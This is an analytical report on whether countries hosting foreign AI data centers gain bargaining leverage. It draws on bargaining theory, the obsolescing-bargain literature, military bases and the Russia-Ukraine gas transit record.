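# When Hosting Foreign Strategic Infrastructure Gives a State Bargaining Power: Historical Precedents and AI Compute

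## What host-state leverage means, and why AI data centers raise the question

Host-state leverage is the bargaining power a country gets from hosting another country's important infrastructure. Governments have long let foreign powers and companies build air bases, pipelines, canals, ports, refineries and telephone networks on their territory. Some later used these facilities to win more money, a change of policy, or a better result in an unrelated dispute. Others tried and got little, and many never tried. The subject has returned because American and Chinese companies are building AI data centers in dozens of countries, and governments asked to host them want to know whether they will gain bargaining power as well as tax revenue.

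### The terms, with a farmer and a dairy

Suppose a farmer lets a dairy put a milk-cooling station on the edge of her land. A large food group stands behind the dairy and fights its battles. The farmer is in the position of the host state, the state on whose territory the infrastructure stands. The dairy is the owner, meaning the foreign government or company that owns, leases or runs it. The food group corresponds to the home state, the government behind the owner. (With a military base the home state is itself the owner.)

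Now the farmer wants the dairy to pave her road. She has leverage if she can get the road by threatening to end, restrict or reprice the arrangement. Whether she can depends mostly on each side's outside option, the best thing it can do once the arrangement is over. Hers might be renting the corner to another dairy or putting sheep on it. The dairy's might be a second station on a neighbor's land. A substitute site or route like this is a bypass. If the neighbor's station is already running, her threat won't get her the road. If it would take eight months to build and the milk would spoil in the meantime, paving the road may cost the dairy less than losing the milk.

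She has three options, and a host state has the same three. She can restrict use, for example by closing the gate at night or, at the extreme, by ending the arrangement. She can raise the price. Or she can take control by changing the locks and running the station herself, which requires knowing how to run it and where to buy the parts. All three also hurt her, since she loses rent or goodwill, and the dairy will discount any threat that would hurt her more than the road is worth.

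### Income and prestige are something else

A host can benefit from foreign infrastructure without having any leverage. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), lists construction spending, operating jobs and tax revenue as direct benefits of hosting AI data centers. The host receives these in return for providing the site. It has leverage only if it could get something more by threatening to withdraw the site, and a government that has come to rely on the money may be less willing to make that threat.

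Trinidad and Tobago, a country of 1.5 million people, signed agreements with American technology companies in the summer of 2026, and the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* reports that critics asked almost immediately what the country was getting in return, and warns that small hosts could end up as mere "landlords" of the machines. Earning income from data centers does not by itself give a host country influence over the companies that use them.

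Prestige is even easier to mistake for bargaining power. In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Yet Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that the Emiratis "couldn't ask for much" in those negotiations. Persuading Washington to allow the chip exports at all was already difficult.

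Some benefits also come without anyone making a threat. If the home state decides to defend an expensive site against attack, the host gets protection it might otherwise have had to pay for. That protection is valuable, but it doesn't show what the host could extract in a dispute.

### What stands in the building, and who puts it there

An AI data center is a large building full of specialized chips, wired together so that thousands of them can work on one job. The site also has transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment. It holds software, training data and model weights, which are the long lists of numbers that make up a finished AI model. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion, its area at more than 450 soccer fields and its electricity at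 enough for the population of Seattle. According to Epoch AI's data, 99 large sites have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

Most of the money spent on an AI data center goes into equipment that is not tied to the site. According to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost, and construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators make up the rest. Owners replace the chips and servers every three to six years. Nearly all the spending on a canal, by contrast, goes into excavation, which cannot be moved.

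These data centers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through a large computing cluster until the model's weights are good enough. Inference runs the finished model for users, as when somebody types a question into a chatbot. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that training can happen almost anywhere with power, land and a connection, but that inference has to be near its users because even small delays matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, however, think the round trip to a distant server is not a significant factor in most AI use today, though it may become one for self-driving cars or live translation. They add that privacy and data laws oblige companies to do some of the work inside a given country anyway. The length of the delay matters a good deal to a host because, if users hardly notice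 it, a company can serve them from a neighboring country instead.

Nobody can store inference in advance, however, the way a country stores oil or gas. Leicht's mid-2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* makes this point about countries that import AI services, but it applies to owners too. When an inference site stops, its share of the work stops immediately unless there is spare capacity elsewhere.

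According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 percent is in China, and about 18 percent is in all other countries combined. The American share is still growing. Using Epoch AI data, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States accounted for 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026. Several rich countries have very little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

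Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The best count of sites outside the United States, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), covers 775 existing and planned projects up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of these projects, but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects described as having AI uses. These numbers are rough, since projects with no identifiable operator made up 36 percent of the total value and data from China were thin. Still, an American company seems to run the typical expensive AI site abroad. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all investing in Malaysia, for instance. But Kenya hosts Chinese-built centers, and the Chinese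 firm Range IDC has committed $5 billion to one in Batam, Indonesia.

The Abu Dhabi campus fits this pattern only partly, because an Emirati company, G42, leads the consortium there, with American partners. It still belongs in the discussion because foreign companies are due to use it and its chips come from the United States under license. The host owns much of the facility but needs the home state's permission to install the chips. In this report, "hosted AI compute" means AI data centers that foreign companies own or use.

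### The claim

Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, argue in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) that if significant parts of the American AI industry come to depend on facilities abroad, host states "may acquire structural leverage over U.S. technological and economic decisions". They are writing for the home state, so they present as a risk what a host would call an opportunity. A host could use this leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the United States would find it hard to unwind because moving the facilities would cost so much. The researchers compare the risk to the concentration of advanced chip-making in Taiwan, though they call the analogy imperfect and do not expect data centers to become that concentrated. They worry that training clusters that are slow and costly to rebuild might gather in a few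 places outside the United States.

This careful claim depends heavily on its "if." With 72 percent of recent capacity in the United States, the condition does not hold today for the industry as a whole, though it could come to hold for a single company or kind of work. The relocation cost is also still an assumption, since the paper, the first in a planned series, offers no estimate.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further, arguing that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the position of OPEC's members in the oil market. Even a single-digit percentage share, they argue, would probably be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly take it offline. But an OPEC government usually controls its own wells. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a Microsoft data center in Kenya would remain largely foreign-operated,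 that Kenya would not automatically control the models on it, and that the hardware would still depend on foreign suppliers. Such a host may be able to shut down a data center even if it cannot run one, and the OPEC comparison requires at least that a shutdown be credible.

Others doubt that hosting data centers gives most countries, or any country, much leverage. Leicht thinks the modest clusters that most governments plan are too small a share of the world total to give them leverage. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points out that oil can be captured at a single place, the oil field, whereas computing depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, each with its own chokepoint. An old-style embargo is therefore unlikely to work, which leaves only pressure that is "far more limited and conditional".

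The countries with most at stake are the ones policy writers call AI middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines them as places that have no developer of the most advanced models but can still affect how companies deploy those models, through their market, regional influence or regulation. The definition does not include hosting data centers as a source of influence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) identifies physical and industrial AI (robotics, manufacturing, semiconductors and the data that factories produce) as the most realistic opening for such countries, rather than hosting. This paper and another Brookings publication, released five weeks apart, give middle powers rather different impressions of what a data center would do for them. The two are compatible, since the other publication describes a possible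 danger to Washington, while *Middle power AI agency* describes the best use of a middle power's effort.

### Data centers as the new military bases

Kody McKinley, a veteran of U.S. Army special operations, makes the most direct comparison with older infrastructure in *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025), which includes a section headed "Data Centers Are the New Military Bases". He argues that as Washington cuts troops and closes or merges sites in the Middle East, American-backed data centers are taking over some of the less visible work that bases used to do. In his view, they tie a partner to American technology and keep Chinese suppliers out, and if done right, they could be harder to dislodge than a forward operating base.

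In this account the leverage belongs to the United States. McKinley's main example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024, which came with a board seat and governance assurances. White House officials credited the deal with pushing G42 to unwind its ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Washington can also use export licenses to control who may enter a building, and to audit or revoke model access, data location and administrator rights. CNAS (2025), a think tank on American security policy, makes the same claim more broadly, arguing that the nation that leads in deploying computing power around the world will have critical leverage over the rules for its use.

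As originally drawn, the comparison with bases is unfavorable to the host, though it is not obvious that it should be. Governments that hosted bases sometimes pressured the home state, and if data centers serve Washington as bases do, they might give hosts the same opportunity. McKinley supplies some evidence for this. When American rules made cloud computing in the Gulf slower to buy, customers' purchasing departments used Huawei's data centers in Riyadh as a ready alternative to bargain over price, terms and schedules. This leverage was commercial and fairly small. It came from having a rival supplier at hand and had little to do with hosting itself.

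### What the older cases can settle

Historical cases are useful because nearly all the arguments about AI concern what might happen. In the older cases, the host state made the threat, the owner paid or left, and the result is on record. As with AI data centers, a foreign party had invested heavily in one place and needed the local government's consent to keep using it.

Historical precedents can also mislead. The famous ones probably overstate hosts' bargaining power, because people remember dramatic cases, and hosts that asked for more and got nothing leave few records. In several of these cases, much of the host's leverage came from geography, because few places are suitable for a canal between two oceans. Many places could host a data center. A canal or strait also stays valuable for decades, while the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024,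 according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a data center that is the largest when it opens will have a quarter of the capacity of the largest one twenty months later.

A military base can be valuable because its region is dangerous, but for a data center, danger is only a reason to build somewhere else. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and by September the Emirates were revising the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

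A sensible way to use the record is to put the same checks to every case, old or new, in roughly this order:

1. What would each side lose if the arrangement ended?
2. How soon could the owner do without the host? Oil and gas pipelines are a good place to look, because transit countries have so often overrated their position.
3. Would a rival pay for the site? Air bases in Central Asia and Djibouti test this.
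4. Who inside the host state can refuse? The Philippine Senate did in 1991, against the wishes of the president.
5. Can the host restrict the site to win a separate dispute, as Turkey and Iceland tried to do with American bases?
6. If the host takes control, does it end up with something that still works? Suez and Panama bear on this, and so do foreign-owned refineries, gas companies, chipmakers and telephone networks.
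7. What does a long lease leave the host able to change? Hambantota in Sri Lanka and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean are the contested examples.
8. Could the host ask for a share of what the site produces instead of rent, as Australia has with the intelligence station at Pine Gap?

Applying the second and sixth checks to a data center requires evidence about how long the owner would take to move the computing elsewhere, and what a government could do, legally and practically, with machines whose software someone else controls from abroad. Cases involving canals and air bases cannot provide that evidence.

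## Working out what each side would lose if the arrangement ended

Five numbers are enough for a first estimate of what a host state can charge. Take an invented foreign air base, with amounts in millions of dollars:

- V is what the base is worth to its owner each year: 500.
- A is what the best substitute would be worth each year: 400. It might be an airfield farther from the area the owner patrols.
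- K is the one-time cost of moving there: 600.
- T is the number of years over which the owner would spread that cost: 10.
- C is what hosting costs the host each year in land, policing and political trouble: 40.

If the owner leaves, it gives up 100 a year in value and pays 60 a year for the move. So it will pay up to 160 a year to stay:

V − A + K/T = 500 − 400 + 600/10 = 160

The host will accept no less than 40. Any rent between 40 and 160 leaves both sides better off than ending the arrangement would, and two equally patient parties settle halfway, at 100. The rent can take the form of cash, weapons, aid or a change of policy, as long as both sides can put a rough value on it.

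If moving would cost 100 instead of 600, the owner's limit would drop to 110 and the halfway rent to 75. Both would fall because the owner could move more cheaply, even if it stayed.

The value of the base matters less than one might expect. A base worth 5,000 a year with a substitute worth 4,900 commands the same rent as the one above, because only the difference between V and A enters the sum. The owner's time horizon, on the other hand, matters a lot. An owner that needs the base for just three more years would have to recover the 600 at 200 a year, so its limit rises to 300 and the halfway rent to 170. (All this ignores interest. At 5 percent, 600 spread over ten years comes to about 78 a year, not 60.)

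### How far to trust the halfway point

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses a house sale to show how impatience affects the price. The seller would accept as little as £50,000, the buyer would pay up to £70,000, and if both are equally impatient the likely price is £60,000. A buyer desperate for a house might pay £69,000 to a seller in no hurry. Muthoo thinks poor countries often get worse trade deals than rich ones for this reason. A host that needs the next payment to cover its budget should likewise expect less than 100.

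Bargaining theory gives some support for the even split. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties want to agree soon because they dislike delay in one model and because the talks may break down in the other. As this pressure to agree becomes very small, both models approach John Nash's bargaining solution. For two similar parties dividing money, that solution is an even split of whatever they gain compared with having no agreement.

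When a rival makes an offer, it becomes harder to decide what "no agreement" means. Suppose another country offers the host 90 a year for the air base. A host already getting 100 would lose by leaving for 90, and the owner knows it, so the offer should not change the rent. Treating 90 as the least the host will now accept would wrongly raise the halfway rent to 125. In Muthoo's house sale, a second buyer's offer of £59,000 does nothing for a seller who can already get £60,000, but an offer of £62,000 forces the first buyer to match it. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this reasoning against the simpler method of splitting the difference between outside options. The prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless somebody would take it did well by comparison.

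The range from 40 to 160 is more reliable than its midpoint, because the host would not accept less than 40 and the owner would not pay more than 160. The midpoint of 100 is a reasonable guess, but the actual payment depends on how the two sides bargain.

### The damage before a substitute is ready

The yearly rent applies only if the owner has time to move in an orderly way. In a sudden closure, the substitute worth 400 a year may not exist yet. The damage until a bypass works is then roughly V times the replacement time, which is how long the owner would need to get the bypass working.

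In the example of the cheap move, K was 100 and the rent was 75. If the other airfield needs 18 months of work, closing the base today would cost the owner 500 × 1.5 = 750, or ten years' rent. The host was making 35 a year after its costs, so it would lose about 53 over the same 18 months. In reality it would probably lose more, because the home state could cut aid or impose sanctions, and a host that shuts a pipeline it takes fuel from would run short itself.

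The damage can be this large even when the rent is small because the rent depends on how good the substitute is once it works, while the damage depends on how long the owner has to wait for it. Stocks and spare capacity reduce the damage without changing the rent much. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners' union.

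Even if the 750 suggests to the host that it has been undercharging, closing the base or seriously threatening to could drive the owner away, because the owner would then expect a greater risk of closure. Staying brings the owner 425 a year after rent, and moving brings 390 after the cost of the move, so staying is better by 35. If another closure would cost the owner 750, a yearly risk of about 5 percent cancels that advantage. Even if the host cut the rent to its minimum of 40, a risk slightly above 9 percent would make the owner leave. The host would then permanently lose its income from the base and keep only what it had won the first time.

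An owner may also stay and pay for backup facilities. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe a newspaper that depends on somebody else's printing press. The press owner can credibly threaten to withdraw the press, even in breach of contract, because the newspaper would lose heavily within days, before a court could act. A publisher who expects this may pay for standby facilities that would otherwise be a waste of money. Book publishers have less to fear, since they plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country.

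### What makes a threat believable

The ability to do great damage does not by itself get a side a better deal. In an example Muthoo models, a corrupt policeman catches a thief with a stolen million dollars and gets half of it in return for not reporting him. The policeman can't get more by threatening to report the thief. He would get nothing if he did, so the thief can ignore the threat, however harsh the penalty.

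A host state is in the policeman's position whenever closing the site would hurt it and bring it nothing in return. The owner will ask what the host would do after a refusal, and if the host would back down, the 750 is irrelevant.

A host's threat can be credible if the host has a better alternative, such as a rival offering more than the current rent, or if it can cope well while the dispute lasts. Muthoo calls what a party gets during the disagreement its inside option. For example, a seller who enjoys living in her house is less desperate to sell it. A strike fund also helps a union sustain a long dispute. Foreign reserves or other sources of income help a host in the same way, and so does choosing a restriction mild enough to keep up for months.

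A government can also strengthen its position by making it harder for itself to back down. Muthoo quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. Governments do the same when they promise the public that a base will close unless the terms improve. The more a government would suffer for breaking its promise, the stronger its bargaining position, which can give an elected government with a thin majority an advantage over a secure autocrat. But the owner's government may have made promises of its own. If both would suffer too much by backing down, the arrangement may end even though both wanted it to continue.

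### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

The calculation so far assumes that the base is already built. Before construction, when the owner could build at either site for the same money, the cost of moving, K, is zero. The owner would then pay at most 100, and the halfway rent is 70. Once the owner has built the base, the halfway rent is 100, so the host could ask for another 30 a year without having done anything in between.

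Economists call this the hold-up problem. According to Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), it arises when an investment is worth much less in any other use and the contract doesn't cover everything, so the other side can renegotiate later. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, at which the press owner just breaks even. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day, and a second local publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut the payment to just above $3,500 and keep the service. Without the second publisher, the payment could fall to about $2,500 before the owner would earn more by moving the press.

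The solution Klein and colleagues emphasize is for one party to own both sides of the business. A mining company can't buy the state it mines in, so that leaves the two kinds of contract they describe, one that a court enforces and one that holds because a party that cheats loses future business.

Raymond Vernon applied this kind of reasoning to governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler 2004) restates his argument, known as the obsolescing bargain. The investor starts out ahead because it can choose among several countries and may have skills that the host lacks, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine or oil field, the host can hold those assets hostage. Meanwhile the host learns the business, local competitors appear, and large profits visibly flow abroad.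 The government then asks for more, perhaps beginning with higher taxes and sometimes ending with expropriation, the taking of the company's property.

Vernon's account depends on two changes. Once the investor has sunk its money, leaving automatically becomes costly. The host must also learn the business, which makes it easier to do without the investor, but that may take decades or never happen. There is also an innocent reason why early contracts look outrageous once a mine is profitable. The company might have found nothing in the ground, so it asked for generous terms to cover that risk.

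### How well Vernon's prediction has held

The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s fitted Vernon's account well, but some investors still protected themselves. Eden and colleagues recount Theodore Moran's study of two American copper companies that Chile nationalized. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by enlisting Washington's help, moving rigs out of the country and canceling new investments.

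The larger objection is that many investors never hand over what the host would need to replace them. A host that seizes a factory may still lack the parent company's new technology, parts made in other countries, or the parent's access to export markets. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Kobrin accepted that bargains obsolesce in mining and oil, but found no such general tendency in manufacturing. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the plant was fairly self-contained. But where technology kept changing and production spread across borders, the bargain obsolesced very slowly, and the company's position might even improve.

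Kobrin measured bargaining outcomes by the parent company's share of each subsidiary, which would miss a government that raised taxes without changing ownership. Case studies are nevertheless consistent with his findings. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered, when they wanted access to its market. Their position grew stronger afterwards as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers. Kobrin notes that even in oil, companies regained some bargaining power when production moved into deep water and became technically harder.

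It is more doubtful that law has ended the problem. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that governments can no longer easily renegotiate resource contracts, because international investment agreements protect the investors, so governments must get the first contract right. A tribunal award does add to what a host loses by breaking a contract. But according to Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, Vernon expected hosts to go on asking investors, "What have you done for me lately?" He thought that bilateral investment treaties promised little and that governments could easily breach them.

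The record to 2006 gives Vernon some support. Expropriations became much rarer after the 1970s but picked up again from the mid-1990s, even though investment treaties had been multiplying since the mid-1980s. Mining and petroleum were still the most exposed industries, and expropriations tended to rise and fall with mineral prices. The treaties may have improved investors' compensation, but they didn't stop governments from trying to expropriate.

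Vernon's theory has more trouble explaining why so few governments expropriated on a large scale. Of more than 300 regimes that governed 79 developing countries in the era of mass expropriation, only 28 did so, although many more had foreign mines and factories they could have seized. Financial crises made expropriation less likely, though one might expect them to tempt a government.

Part of the explanation may be that governments don't weigh gains and losses for the country as a whole. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* tested whether takings followed a calculation of national welfare, found no support for that idea, and concluded that governments' political self-interest explained the takings better. For the air base, C should therefore measure the burden on the people who make the decision. A president may still reject a base that brings the country 100 a year if the governing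 coalition would collapse over it.

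## Finding out how soon the owner could do without the host: oil and gas transit

In the air-base example, a sudden closure cost the owner ten years' rent because the other airfield needed 18 months of work, which was an invented figure. For a real site, someone has to find out how long the alternative would take to get ready. Pipelines are good cases for learning how to do this because many of their volumes, prices and opening dates are on record.

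Replacement time runs from the owner's decision to leave until it can send its full volume another way, so it includes more than construction. In 1993 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, obtained a lease on land in Belarus for a pipeline to Germany that would avoid Ukraine. This line, Yamal–Europe, opened in 1998 (Hubert and Ikonnikova 2009, *Investment Options and Bargaining Power*). Its compressor stations were late, so it did not reach its planned 28 billion cubic meters (bcm) a year until 2006. Gazprom therefore waited five years for the first gas and thirteen for the planned amount. Ukraine was still carrying several times as much, and Gazprom had no other route for most of that gas.

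Estimating how soon the owner of any site could do without the host requires four dates: when the owner decided on a bypass, when it got its last permit, when the bypass first worked and when it worked fully. The estimate also requires the share of the load that the bypass can take, and the stocks or spare capacity that could cover any shortfall.

### Ukraine, from 90 percent of the gas to none

The Soviet Union's early gas exports came from fields in western Ukraine, and it kept using that corridor after most production had moved to Siberia. So when the union broke up, over 90 percent of Russia's gas exports to Europe crossed Ukraine, now a foreign country, as Pirani, Sharples and colleagues (2020) recount in *Implications of the Russia-Ukraine gas transit deal for alternative pipeline routes*. Naftogaz, a Ukrainian state company, controlled the pipelines. Gazprom was technically its customer,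 but this check treats Gazprom as the owner because it was the foreign party that would have to find another route.

Through the 1990s Russia and Ukraine quarreled over fees, unpaid bills and Ukraine's resale of Russian gas. From 2001 Ukraine received about 25 bcm of gas a year as its transit fee. It bought roughly another 30 bcm at around $40 per thousand cubic meters, while European customers paid $100 to $120. The European price is probably too high a benchmark for measuring the concession. Hubert and Ikonnikova doubt that Ukraine would have paid it even without pipelines to offer, and Latvia and Lithuania were paying about $50. With a benchmark of $40 to $60, Ukraine's position as a transit country was worth between $1 billion and $2.1 billion a year, most of it in the gas it received as its fee.

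These terms did not last. World gas prices rose sharply, a new government took office in Kyiv after the Orange Revolution of 2004, and the two countries could not agree on what Ukraine should pay. In January 2006 Russia cut its deliveries by the amount meant for Ukraine's own use. Ukraine took gas from the transit pipelines instead, Western importers complained, and Russia quickly backed down.

The cutoff of January 2009 was far worse. According to Pirani, Stern and Yafimava's *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009*, Russian gas exports to Ukraine stopped on 1 January and exports through Ukraine to the rest of Europe stopped on 7 January. Both resumed on 20 January, after the two sides had signed new ten-year contracts. Ukraine was carrying about 80 percent of Russia's gas exports to Europe, according to FEEM's *Russia-Ukraine-Europe gas crisis of January 2009*, so the shortfall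 came to about a fifth of Europe's daily gas demand. In the Balkans, part of the population lost its heating.

Gazprom could not have built another route during a two-week dispute, and Europe could not have replaced Gazprom's gas in that time. Judged by the damage the dispute caused, Ukraine's position was very strong. But Ukraine had lost its own supply first, and the dispute gave both Russia and its customers another reason to want a route that avoided Ukraine.

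Ukraine had bought no gas directly from Russia since November 2015, so by 2019 Gazprom could no longer threaten to cut off that supply. By then Gazprom had one pipeline under the Baltic Sea, Nord Stream, had nearly finished another beside it, and had laid TurkStream under the Black Sea. It now wanted Ukraine mainly as a reserve route. In April 2018 its representatives spoke of sending 10 to 15 bcm a year through Ukraine, and late in the talks it proposed a contract for just one year.

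The transit deal signed on 30 December 2019 was much better for Ukraine. According to *Temporary stabilisation* (2019), by the Warsaw research center OSW, Gazprom agreed to pay for the transit of 65 bcm in 2020 and 40 bcm a year from 2021 to 2024, whether or not it shipped the gas. Gazprom also paid Naftogaz $2.9 billion that an arbitration court had awarded, after insisting for months that Ukraine drop the claim. In return, Ukraine withdrew a newer claim of about $12.3 billion and gave up on collecting an antitrust fine of $7.3 billion.

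OSW attributes these concessions to timing. Nord Stream 2 was late and TurkStream could not yet deliver at full capacity, so without a contract Gazprom would have defaulted on its obligations to European customers. Ukraine had prepared by storing a record of almost 22 bcm of gas, enough to get through the winter. The contracted volume is high for the one year when Gazprom had little choice, and drops once Gazprom expected its new lines to work. Even so, Ukraine's transit income was set to fall from about $3 billion a year to a guaranteed minimum of roughly half that.

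Russian gas kept crossing Ukraine for almost three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. The flow stopped on 1 January 2025. President Zelenskiy had rejected any new arrangement that would send money to Moscow during the war, according to Energy Connects' *Russia and Ukraine End Five Decades of Gas Transit to Europe*. Gas prices in Europe rose slightly, and only Moldova had real problems, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *What the End of Ukraine Gas Transit Means* (2025). bne IntelliNews' *Russian gas transit through Ukraine ends* (2025) estimated that the EU lost about 5 percent of its gas supply and Ukraine lost €1 billion in income.

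The table lists Ukraine's gas transit volumes alongside the bypasses in service at the time. The 1990s figure comes from Novyny.LIVE's *How Ukraine ended the era of Russian gas transit*, the 2018 to 2021 figures from OSW, and the 2024 figure from Aurora Energy Research's *End of an Era*. The table leaves out Blue Stream, a smaller Black Sea line to Turkey.

| Year | Russian gas through Ukraine (bcm) | Bypasses in service, with yearly capacity (bcm) |
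|---|---|---|
| 1990s | up to 146 | none until Yamal–Europe opened in 1998 |
| 2018 | 86.8 | Yamal–Europe 28, Nord Stream 55 |
| 2019 | 89.6 | the same |
| 2020 | 65 (contract) | the same, plus TurkStream 31.5, not yet fully connected |
| 2021 | 40 (contract) | the same |
| 2024 | 14.3 | TurkStream 31.5 |
| 2025 | 0 | TurkStream 31.5 |

New bypasses do not explain the last two rows. Gazprom had fewer bypasses in 2024 than in 2019, yet Ukraine's route mattered much less because customers had left. The EU's energy commissioner said in September 2024 that Russian gas deliveries had fallen from 150 bcm annually before the war to less than 50 in 2023, according to benborges.xyz's *Russia's gas sector is running out of options* (2025). Warwick Business School found that 39 percent of the Russian gas that reached Europe in 2024 came by ship as liquefied natural gas. Replacement time therefore has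 to account for the owner's customers too, since they may find another supplier before the owner finds another route.

Ukraine did not seek a concession when it ended gas transit, and it won none. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that each party may have hoped another would give way to keep the gas flowing, but that all of them preferred to take the losses rather than concede.

### What an unbuilt pipeline is worth

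Nord Stream was an expensive way to move gas. Hubert and Ikonnikova estimate that modernizing Ukraine's system would have been the cheapest way to add capacity, up to about 15 bcm a year. A second Yamal line would have cost at least twice as much per unit of capacity, and Nord Stream at least twice as much as the Yamal line. Russia's Western partners hesitated over that cost for years. A German–Russian consortium announced the project in late 2005, and gas began to flow in November 2011.

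Hubert and Ikonnikova analyze how such a line affects Russia's bargaining position by treating gas exports as a joint business whose profit the countries must share. For each possible group of countries, they calculate the profit it could earn with the pipelines it could use or build without the others. A group without Russia earns nothing because it has no gas to sell. Each country's share of the profit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average profit the country adds when it joins the business, taken over all the orders in which the countries could join one at a time.

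Suppose countries join a gas deal one at a time, and each country's share of the profit is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival lets the gas start flowing. If Ukraine is the only route, Russia and Ukraine each arrive last in half the orders, so each gets half the profit. Now add an equally good route that needs both Belarus and Poland. The four countries can arrive in 24 orders, and Ukraine comes after Russia in 12 of them. In 6 of those 12, Belarus and Poland have also arrived before Ukraine, so the gas is already flowing. Ukraine makes the difference in only the other 6, so its share falls from a half to a quarter. Russia's share rises only from 6/12 to 7/12, because Belarus and Poland take 1/12 each. If Russia could lay an equally cheap pipeline straight to its customers, it would keep all the profit.

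With real costs the calculation is longer but works the same way. These are the resulting shares of the profit, in percent:

| | Existing pipelines only | New pipelines available at once | New pipelines after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 57.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 |
| Ukraine | 31.8 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Belarus | 11.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Poland | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

(Slovakia, Latvia and Lithuania get the small remainder.)

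Hubert and Ikonnikova chose their demand figures so that no new pipeline was worth building as long as all the countries cooperated. Ukraine's share thus falls by two-thirds because of pipelines that would stand empty or never be built. Nord Stream accounts for most of the fall. If it is the only option added to the existing network, Ukraine's share drops to 15.1 percent. A much cheaper overland line through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia leaves Ukraine with 23.5 percent, because Russia would need three other hosts to agree to it. In a later lecture, *Gas Pipelines and Power* (2023), Hubert suggested that the gain in bargaining power may justify a pipeline that nobody needs for supply.

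Russia seems to have bargained in this way. It promoted the overland line in the late 1990s and shelved it shortly after the 2001 agreement with Ukraine. Hubert and Ikonnikova count the shelving among Russia's concessions. Ukraine reacted as the model predicts when Russia began building a 260-kilometer oil pipeline around Ukraine. ESMAP's *Cross-Border Oil and Gas Pipelines* (2003), a World Bank study by the energy economist Paul Stevens, reports that Ukraine offered lower oil tariffs if Russia would suspend construction.

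Replacement time enters in the last column of the table, which is a weighted average of the other two. If τ is the number of years before a new pipeline works and r is the yearly discount rate, the weight on the "available at once" column is:

1/(1 + r)^τ

With a four-year delay and a rate of 10 percent, the weight is about 0.68, which gives Ukraine roughly 17 percent. A two-year delay would give it about 14 percent, and a six-year delay about 20 percent. In this range, the length of the delay matters less than whether a bypass is possible at all.

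The model's predictions were fairly close to the record. From the gas deals of 2001 and 2002, Hubert and Ikonnikova estimate that Ukraine got between 17 and 22 percent of the profit and Belarus between 5.7 and 6.5 percent. But the comparison depends on guesses about what gas would have cost Ukraine without transit and what it cost Russia to supply. Other guesses put Ukraine's share anywhere from 14 to 27 percent. The Shapley value is also only one of several rules for dividing a joint profit, and another, the nucleolus, gives Ukraine only 10 percent with the same pipelines and the same delay.

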